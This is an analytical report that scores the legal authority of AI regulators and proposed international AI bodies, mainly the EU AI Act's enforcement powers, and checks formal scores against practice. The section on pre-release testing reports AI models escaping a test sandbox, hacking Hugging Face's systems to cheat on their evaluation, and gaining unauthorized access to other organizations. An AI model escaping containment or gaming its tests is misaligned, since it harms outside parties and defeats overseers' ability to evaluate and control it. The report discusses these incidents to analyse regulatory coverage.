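The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", but a company that ignores the request can be fined, so these measures are binding too. An order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for the harsher step of taking the model off the market. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU measures have to be proportionate.

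In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. A developer might contest this power because it appears in the implementing regulation, whose legal basis is two provisions about procedure.

A fine can reach 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four punishable acts with the same maximum fine, so a company can be fined as much for obstructing the Commission as for breaking the safety rules. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must act within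 five years of the offence. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Under the Act, a model can go on sale without the Commission's prior approval unless the Commission intervenes. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would set a similar rule.

### Coding the office and the Commission

The Act's definition of the AI Office as the Commission applies even to Article 92, which names the office as the evaluator.

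Both codings use the national scale. As a unit inside the Commission, the office gets 1/3 for autonomy, since the commissioners can direct its work and take the final decisions. The Commission itself gets 2/3 because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and governments cannot dismiss them at will. It doesn't get the highest score because the member states and the European Parliament set its budget every year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission misses the highest score for the same reason, since its budget is also set annually by others.

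These codes are illustrative:

| Function | Power and legal text | Bindingness | Office as a unit | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Can start the procedure for a new implementing or delegated act (Arts. 51 and 92) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Rule making | Adopts binding rules on evaluations, which member states can block (Arts. 92 and 98) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Monitoring | Demands information and access to models (Arts. 91 and 92) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
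| Enforcement | Restricts models and imposes fines (Arts. 93 and 101) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| *Knowledge generation* | An evaluation that raises serious concern can justify an order to reduce the risk (Arts. 92 and 93) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Rule making scores the same in both columns because a committee of member states votes on the Commission's implementing acts and can block them by qualified majority. On the sheet, this counts as needing government approval, which lowers autonomy to 1/3. A coder who thought a right to block was weaker than a right to approve would give the Commission 0.82 here as well. The power is also narrow, because the Parliament and the member states wrote developers' main duties and the Commission can mostly fill in procedures and adjust which models count as posing systemic risk.

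Bindingness is 1 throughout, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.82 comes entirely from autonomy. The lower figure matches that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the higher one matches those of the US nuclear and aviation regulators.

The legal definition makes the office part of the Commission, not an outside body that refers cases to it, which counts against treating the commissioners as a separate authority. A stricter coder might do so anyway and credit the office only with what it can decide alone. The office would then score 0 on every function, like the British institute, because it could only hold talks with developers and recommend action.

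The choice of coding makes no difference to a developer that receives a demand for documents, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether politicians could overrule the technical staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. The same commissioners decide whether to fine an American developer. The 0.58 is therefore the better figure for comparing the office with a national institute, and the 0.82 for comparing the EU's system with an established regulator.

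### The first requests for information

Press reports disagree on when the Commission first used these powers. In late August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that it had done so that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives 14 October as the date of the requests to those two companies. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin that day, but she had already described the first ones on 9 October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

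The number of recipients is less certain. The figure of more than 30 companies comes from Borak's press report, while Virkkunen described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both could be right if the Commission also wrote to smaller developers. Mätzler's account suggests that it did, since providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

On safety, the requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), evaluation by outsiders, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euractiv reports that they also covered copyright. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, but the AI Act makes no such exception.

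OpenAI and Anthropic may have received a second, more specific round of questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask about security breaches during their tests and whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU.

Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. Most of that delay would have fallen before 2 August, when the power to demand access under Article 92 began, so it is weak evidence about how well Article 92 works.

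### Does the Act cover testing before release?

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests.

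The Act clearly covers both companies as providers of models in Europe, but there is a dispute over whether it covers the break-in. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-in because the agents escaped during a test. The exemption's purpose supports their argument, since a developer must be able to study a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

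According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for example to Hugging Face's users in the EU. The Act's text gives this view only limited support. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and this incident was unplanned.

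The Commission has a stronger argument where the model was already on the market. The exemption covers only testing before release, and a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks continues afterwards. If Sol was on the market in July, the exemption would not cover further tests on it. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. On this reading, the exemption might cover only the tests on the unreleased model.

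Internal use could also bring a model within the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts a model as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This would give the Commission a stronger basis for regulating an unreleased model that a developer uses in its own business than one that it is only testing.

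Timing is another problem, because the break-in happened in July and the power to fine began on 2 August. Developers already had to manage systemic risks, but EU law restricts penalties for conduct that was not punishable when it took place. The Commission could try to avoid the problem by showing that a company's safeguards remained inadequate after 2 August. It could also fine a company for a misleading answer to one of its requests, whatever a court decided about the break-in.

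The sheet records this dispute in the description of what the powers cover. For models on the market, the Commission's monitoring score is 0.82 on either reading. A separate row for models still in testing would score 0.82 on the Commission's reading and 0 on the lawyers'. In the US, a drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's clearance to test a new drug on people. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no equivalent power over AI, even though a model can do damage during testing.

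### Staff and speed

Just before the powers took effect, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In September the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to Uuk's summary. Pisonero Hernández also gives 40, out of 140 staff in the whole office. These figures probably describe the same group. If the requests went to more than 30 companies, the unit has little more than one person per company.

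The office can call on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks, and its members can carry out evaluations for the Commission. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. But most of the experts have jobs elsewhere, so they add more specialist knowledge than working hours.

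Two members of the European Parliament have criticized the Commission's response:

- Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may concern which came first.
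- Axel Voss, a political ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology.

Virkkunen replied that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She has also promised "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Her reply does not answer Voss's complaint, which was about enforcement. It also assumes that the Commission is right about testing, because rules that did not cover testing would be inadequate for an agent that escaped from the laboratory.

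As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company, so it had fined neither. A spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies received". Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

The AI Office is moving at roughly the Commission's usual speed, judging by the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. The first fine followed two years later. Voss may still be right, because developers replace their leading models every few months, and a two-year case would end long after the model at issue had gone out of use.

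## Scoring international AI bodies, existing and proposed

No worldwide AI body can fine a developer or oblige a government to do so, although the European Commission can fine developers that break EU rules. The UN's two AI bodies and the network of national institutes all score 0 for rule making, monitoring and enforcement. Governments and researchers have proposed stronger institutions, but their proposals tend to list tasks without specifying the powers needed to carry them out. The codes below are illustrative and use the international scale for autonomy.

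### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

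The panel writes one summary report a year and adds thematic briefs if it thinks they are necessary. The resolution does not require governments to approve the text, so the panel has more freedom over its wording than the IPCC. The resolution also sets no voting rule for the members, so the panel ranks from 7, if they need unanimity, to 9, if a simple majority is enough.

That is close to full autonomy, but the resolution also requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may describe a risk and the research on it, but it may not tell governments what to do, so its bindingness for rule making is 0. Because the formula multiplies autonomy by bindingness, the score is 0 even at rank 9.

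Monitoring also scores 0. The panel's task is to synthesize and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to ask a developer or a government for anything. The European Union's scientific panel has slightly more power, because the Commission can demand documents from a company if that panel makes a substantiated request.

Knowledge generation is harder to code. The sheet gives 0.5 for bindingness if decision makers must formally consider a body's findings. The panel presents its report every year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which makes no decisions. The panel's co-chairs also update the General Assembly, which does make decisions, but only "up to twice a year", with no guaranteed minimum. A strict coder would give 0, while a lenient one would count the yearly presentation as formal consideration and give 0.62 to 0.71, depending on how the members vote. The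 strict code is better because no government has to reply to the report or explain why it disagrees.

The panel would probably rate as having considerable authority over knowledge under the International Authority Database's looser test, because its report is a standing item at the Dialogue. It counts only as a respected adviser under the stricter test.

The panel's future also depends on governments. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that starts in September 2027. The panel's secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies. The UN must make these contributions public. The sheet does not measure dependence on donors, so it belongs in the notes.

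### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other participants that lasts up to two days. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The Dialogue adopts no rules, and the resolution describes it as a platform for discussion.

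Agenda setting is the only function on which it might score above 0. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review of its wider digital policy. Autonomy has rank 1 because governments have to agree on the text. If the review has to consider the common understandings, bindingness is 0.5 and the score is 0.24, or 0 under the alternative conversion. If the review may ignore them, the score is 0 under both conversions.

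Both UN bodies cover only non-military AI. A higher score on any function would still say nothing about autonomous weapons or military cyber operations.

### The network of national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the national institutes and the EU AI Office. It has no treaty and no written power over its members or developers, so it scores 0 on every function. Its new name does not change these scores, because its members and main tasks stayed the same.

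The network does not gain the AI Office's powers either. If the members agreed on a test method and the Commission then wrote it into EU rules, its binding force would be scored in the Commission's row. Basel standards become binding on banks in the same way.

Agreements between individual institutes are just as weak in law. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two governments to exploring closer work between Britain's institute and AI Norway on testing and on the risks of advanced systems. Under its final provisions, it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

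| Function | UN panel | Global Dialogue | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 0 | 0 or 0.24 | 0 |
| Rule making | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Knowledge generation* | 0, or up to 0.71 on a lenient reading | 0 | 0 |

### How to score an unfinished text

If a treaty in force doesn't give a body the power to inspect, the body doesn't have it. But a proposal may omit a power only because nobody has drafted that part yet, so each proposal below gets a low score and a high score for every function it leaves open.

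The low score assumes the weakest arrangement the text allows, which is usually 0. The high score assumes that the drafters would copy the strongest matching power of the international bodies coded earlier:

- 0.71 for agenda setting and for knowledge generation, which several of those bodies reach
- 0.75 for rule making, from ICAO's rules for the high seas
- 1.00 for monitoring, from the IAEA's routine inspections
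- 0.82 for enforcement, from ICAO's power to trigger an airspace ban

A range of 0 to 1.00 means that the text leaves almost everything undecided, not that the body would probably end up at 0.50.

### The September call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with the backing of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Norway and Finland led the initiative. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to look into founding an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" if AI models cross capability thresholds.

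**Standards.** The call does not specify whether the standards would be binding or who would adopt them. If a council adopted them by a two-thirds vote and states could opt out, the institution would score 0.53, like ICAO. If every state had to agree and then ratify, the score would be 0.24, or 0 under the alternative conversion. Voluntary standards would score 0.

**Verification.** The score depends on how the institution would "enable" verification. Sending inspectors might earn as much as the IAEA's 1.00, while publishing test methods and leaving states to check one another would score 0.

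The power to convene states would strengthen agenda setting, a function that most AI proposals overlook. If the head of the institution could call a meeting alone and states had to address the matter, the score would be 0.71. It would be 0 if any state could block the meeting. The power also depends on verification, since an institution that cannot see test results will not know when a model has crossed a threshold. A developer or its government could prevent a meeting by keeping the results private.

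The call provides for no sanctions. It commits its signatories only to exploring the idea, so a government could sign it and later oppose every version of the institution with binding powers.

### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which France hosted. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

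The declaration is more detailed than the September call but proposes less at the international level. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of test methods and results, and better incident reporting. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" rather than set up a new institution. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" would set or recognize those standards and oversee compliance.

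The declaration therefore scores 0 for rule making and enforcement. Monitoring would score 0.71 if the cooperation mechanism were created and members had to report incidents to its secretariat, but no such duty exists at present.

Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act applies at this stage. The Paris text clearly covers it but, unlike the EU's powers, is not binding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the text lacks teeth. On the scoring sheet, that is correct because the promises are voluntary.

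The declaration leaves much to national law, as Britain's signature shows. The British government promised that national authorities would oversee compliance with standards, but its AI institute cannot set binding standards or oversee a developer that declines to cooperate.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposal is the most legally advanced. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

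Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement creates a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a vote. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. No single state can ultimately block a decision, so the Council counts as an assembly with a qualified majority, which has rank 2.

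The voting rule could let a minority of members decide for the rest in the early years. With three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision, though this would happen only if the other member present abstained. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted.

What they could decide is less clear. The agreement lists these functions:

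- matching countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it
- cooperation on building AI capacity
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- scientific cooperation and open-source software
- promoting global AI governance in step with the UN
- working with other international organizations

None of these involves checking or penalizing a member, so monitoring and enforcement score 0. For rule making, "align and coordinate" most naturally means that the organization would help members agree, which also scores 0. Magliveras thinks the organization could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. If he is right, the score would be 0.47.

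China's account supports the lower figure. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) calls the organization a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on its members' AI development, and names capacity building as the priority. Like the UN resolution, the agreement covers only civilian AI.

Money could matter more than votes. Members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the organization may accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. If it began distributing computing power or training, it could withhold them, as the IMF withholds loans, which would give it real leverage over poorer members. None of the functions listed so far includes that power.

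### Two academic designs

Researchers proposed international AI regulators well before governments did. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) suggested an organization that would serve as a forum and set standards that might or might not be binding. They borrowed a definition of "hard law" with three parts: precise rules, legal obligation, and a third party with authority to interpret and apply the rules. The sheet scores obligation and, through autonomy, part of the third, but not precision. An institution could therefore get a 1 for a binding duty to develop AI "responsibly", even if the duty is too vague for an inspector to tell whether a company had broken it.

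*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the UN panel now tries to. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would do joint research. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would need much authority. It would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

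Ho and colleagues cite ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force as models for this organization, but the three score very differently on the sheet. An organization built like the task force would score 0 on every function and rely on how others react to its lists. One built like ICAO would score 0.53 for its ordinary standards, and one built like the IAEA would score 1.00 for monitoring. A government could endorse the proposal with any of the three in mind.

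Ho and colleagues group the relevant tasks under "International Rulemaking and Enforcement": setting standards, supporting their use, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. None of these is itself a penalty, but a body that issued licences or controlled chips could punish a developer by withholding them. The main difficulties they list include how fast risks change and how to give states a reason to join.

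Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose much stronger powers. Their regime would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. It would work in three stages:

1. **Governance:** rules fix the limit on training, the number of chips that factories may make and who may use them.
2. **Enforcement:** chip sellers check their customers, and hardware blocks training runs above the limit. Regulators can seize illegal chips and fine data centres.
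3. **Verification:** auditors inspect supply chains and records of how data centres used their chips.

These powers score 1 for bindingness in rule making, monitoring and enforcement. The three stages specify tasks but no voting rule, so autonomy could fall anywhere on the scale. An international body that held the powers but could use them only by unanimity would score 0.33 on each function, or 0 under the alternative conversion. If national regulators held them instead, the international body would score 0 and the powers would go in the national tables.

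Some proposed controls work by physical constraint rather than authority. A chip that cannot run jobs above a set size constrains its owner whether or not the owner accepts anyone's right to decide. The authority lies with whoever sets the limit or issues the licence the chip needs to keep working.

Al Ramiah and colleagues chose computing power over capabilities as the trigger because officials can measure it before training ends, and because tests for dangerous abilities can miss unforeseen risks. The September call uses capability thresholds instead. A fixed limit on computing power becomes too loose as training methods improve, because developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. If those revisions took effect automatically, the expert panel would have the kind of authority over knowledge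 that the UN panel lacks.

### The proposals compared

"Unspecified" means that the proposal does not list the function among the body's tasks. The compute regime is scored on the assumption that an international body would hold the powers.

| Function | September call | Paris declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Compute regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
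| Agenda setting | 0–0.71 | Unspecified: 0–0.71 | Unspecified: 0–0.71 | Unspecified: 0–0.71 | Unspecified: 0–0.71 |
| Rule making | 0–0.75 | 0 | 0–0.47 | 0–0.75 | 0.33–0.75 |
| Monitoring | 0–1.00 | 0–0.71 | 0 | 0–1.00 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Enforcement | Unspecified: 0–0.82 | 0 | 0 | Unspecified: 0–0.82 | 0.33–0.82 |
| *Knowledge generation* | 0–0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0, left to a separate commission | 0–0.71 |

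Of the three texts governments have signed, only the Chinese-led agreement contains a voting rule, and none contains a sanction. This is understandable, since states give up the most control when they accept voting rules and sanctions. The number of signatures on a text is therefore a poor guide to support for binding authority.

### Who supports binding authority

The September call drew support from every inhabited continent except South America. Its signatories included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Britain and France later signed the Paris declaration, which mentions the call approvingly but does not repeat its request for an institution. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both.

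Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement in Shanghai and later backed the September call, so support does not divide neatly into a Western camp and a Chinese one. The other founding members of China's organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the first 29 signatories.

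The United States has objected most directly to international authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States also opposed the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel scores 0 for rule making. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

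China supports global governance in principle and prefers to place it under the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for an "authoritative and efficient" UN-centred system and argues that no single country can contain the risks. The report is not a government document, and the government's own treaty is much more modest. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said in November that the new organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South. He did not mention inspections or limits on AI development.

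The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The dialogue scores 0 on the sheet because either side can refuse anything and nothing announced so far binds them. But its two members have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and none of the signed texts covers as many.

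The UN Security Council could already bind both countries, but either can veto its resolutions. The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026.

Countries that want binding rules could also adopt them without the United States and China. A treaty among the September signatories would not bind either government, but its members could bar companies from selling models that had not passed an agreed test. ICAO's members already do something similar when they reject certificates from states with weaker safety rules. The EU can legally restrict models in its own market, and its Commission president signed the call.

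## Checking written powers against practice

A score based on legal texts can overstate or understate the authority a body exercises in practice. ICAO can have an airline banned from every member state's airspace, but it appears never to have done so. The Basel Committee scores 0 on every function, yet many governments outside it adopt its rules.

Zürn and colleagues accept that informal practices matter but prefer to code legal texts, because the coding is repeatable and written rules hold up better in a conflict. They also treat formal rules as the baseline of what states have explicitly recognized.

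Two coders can agree perfectly about a power that everyone ignores, so a repeatable measure may not be valid. The point about conflict is stronger, especially for AI, because a developer may end voluntary access when a test threatens a product launch, leaving an institute with only its legal rights. Iran refused inspections in 2025, which shows that legal rights may not settle a conflict either.

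Comparing AI bodies also requires evidence from practice because their formal scores barely differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier. Almost every body there that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings. Such bodies mostly score 0, so the score cannot distinguish an institute that developers listen to from one they ignore.

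### How well formal authority predicts deference

*Mind the Gap?* (Busch, Heinzel and colleagues, 2020) compared formal scores with a 2016 survey of senior officials in ministries and central banks. The officials rated the secretariats of international organizations in four areas of financial policy and four of agricultural policy. The survey targeted 121 countries and produced 1,785 ratings from 106 of them. The response rate was 38%.

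On a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (all), officials estimated how much of a secretariat's advice their unit had taken into account over the past two years because it saw the secretariat as an expert "whose policy advice can be considered without further examination". The question's wording follows Raz's distinction between deferring to authority and taking advice.

Five of the organizations also appear in both authority datasets: the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank. Busch and colleagues used data from the International Authority Database to divide them into high and low formal authority over expert matters. They also divided the officials' ratings into high and low.

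| Formal authority | High actual authority | Low actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 58.6% of ratings | 41.4% |
| **Low** | 40.3% | 59.7% |

The share of high ratings is 18 percentage points higher in the top row than in the bottom row, so formal authority helps to predict deference. However, predictions based on it are wrong for individual officials roughly 40% of the time.

The results also vary by subject. On tax, officials deferred to the OECD about as much as to any other organization, but in most other fields it ranked near the bottom. The BIS had far more actual authority over banking regulation than its formal score implied, while the FAO had less over bioenergy than its score implied. An AI institute could similarly have a strong reputation for testing cyber risks and a weak one for judging biological risks, so evidence about practice should be reported by subject.

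*The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021) used the same survey to examine why officials defer to nine secretariats. The strongest predictor of deference was whether officials thought a secretariat helped to solve global problems. Perceived objectivity mattered much less, and perceived impartiality had no clear association.

The same officials rated both the secretariats' impact and authority, so a generally good opinion of an organization could have raised both ratings. Liese and colleagues tested for this bias and found no sign of it, though they acknowledge the test has limits. The respondents were civil servants, and AI companies may defer for different reasons.

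### How well statutes predict independence

For national regulators, the equivalent question is whether legal protection keeps politicians out of their decisions. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They collected the dates when 321 chief executives took office and left, and calculated two signs of political control:

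- **Vulnerability** is the share of government changes that a new chief executive followed within six months. If this happened after two of eight changes, vulnerability is 0.25.
- **Turnover** is 1 divided by the average number of years that chief executives stay. An average of five years gives 0.20, close to the mean of 0.19 in the sample.

They put both on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher figure means more independence in practice.

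Regulators with more formal independence also had more practical independence, once the analysis accounted for other differences between countries. The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised practical independence by about 0.2, or a quarter of a standard deviation. An equivalent improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect.

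Without those adjustments, the correlation between formal and practical independence was only 0.03, so comparing the statutes alone would have revealed almost nothing about which regulators were more independent in practice. This may be because countries write more safeguards into law where politicians are more likely to interfere.

Hanretty and Koop use Greece's financial markets regulator to illustrate the limits of legal reform. To become as independent as its German counterpart, the regulator would need both a rule of law as strong as Norway's and the third-highest level of formal independence in the sample.

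Turnover is an imperfect sign because a chief executive may keep the job by being obedient. The researchers looked at the 26 chief executives who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen led agencies where no change of government had brought a new chief executive, so obedience probably doesn't explain their long service.

An agency can also be more independent than the law suggests. In Commonwealth countries, drafters often give ministers broad powers but expect them to be used only in unforeseen circumstances. A British agency that scores 1/3 for autonomy may therefore have more freedom in practice than its score implies.

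### Five indicators for AI bodies

Most AI institutes are too young to measure by the turnover of their chief executives. The following indicators can be collected sooner:

| Indicator | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Use of powers | Requests, inspections, orders and fines each year, and how often the body had grounds to act | Annual reports, case registers, parliamentary answers |
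| Staff and budget per addressee | Staff and spending on a function, divided by the number of companies or states it covers | Budgets, staffing plans |
| Recommendations followed | Share adopted in full, in part or not at all after a fixed period, such as a year | Published recommendations, replies, later safety reports |
| Refusals and their consequences | Each refusal or late answer, and what the body did next | Board reports, court records, freedom of information requests |
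| Withdrawals | States that leave, and companies that end an agreement or leave a market | Treaty records, company announcements |

Each indicator can mislead. A regulator that issues few fines may have frightened companies into compliance, or it may never look for violations. Violations that courts or journalists uncover help show which is more likely. Staffing measures what a body could do, so it does not directly measure deference.

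A high compliance rate is also weak evidence of authority if a body recommends only what companies already plan to do. Coders should separately count the cases in which a company first objected, because only those can show that the company deferred to the body rather than agreed with it all along.

Some compliance rates are easy to calculate. For example, only 32% of the states that restricted travel early in the COVID-19 pandemic had reported their restrictions to WHO a week after it declared an emergency.

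Withdrawals are harder to interpret because strong authority can drive members away. Britain left the EU, the highest-scoring organization in the International Authority Database, after a campaign to "take back control."

Companies and institutes have little reason to publicize refusals under voluntary agreements, so an empty record does not prove that none occurred. When Schwab and colleagues found no law, they recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of source and an outside expert had identified nothing more. Otherwise they marked the coverage as uncertain. Coders can apply the same rule when they find no refusals.

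### Recording practice beside the score

Practice belongs in its own columns or rows, with a date, because it can change faster than the law. This example covers monitoring by one body that has access without power and another that has made little use of its powers so far:

| | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal score** | 0 | 0.82 |
| **Use up to 6 December 2026** | Early access to Mythos and Fable | First requests for information; no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic |
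| **Refusals and consequences** | Some developers reportedly withheld models; the institute could not penalize them | Commission still assessing the two companies' replies |
| **Evidence of deference** | Unclear: companies may cooperate for their own reasons | Unclear: no order has yet tested it |

The institute uses its access. In an account published in July 2026, Schwab and colleagues note that it recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in ten test runs. But access alone does not show that developers defer to the institute.

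The Commission's powers had been in force for only four months, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how it will use them.

A single combined score would hide these differences. If a coder gave the institute 0.8 for practice and the Commission 0, then averaged each figure with that body's formal score, the institute would get 0.40 and the Commission 0.41. The scores would be nearly identical even though the institute lacks a legal right and the Commission has barely used the rights it has.

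### Checking whether two coders agree

The formal scores need checking too. Two people should code the same texts independently, using the same rules. Removing the body's name from the texts also helps, because a coder who thinks of a regulator as powerful may read an unclear clause as giving it more power. The coders should calculate their agreement before they discuss differences, and keep their original codes.

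Suppose two coders each assign 50 bindingness codes:

| | Coder B: 0 | Coder B: 0.5 | Coder B: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: 0** | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| **Coder A: 0.5** | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| **Coder A: 1** | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | 28 | 12 | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 26 + 7 + 9 = 42 codes, or 84%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both coders often choose 0. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

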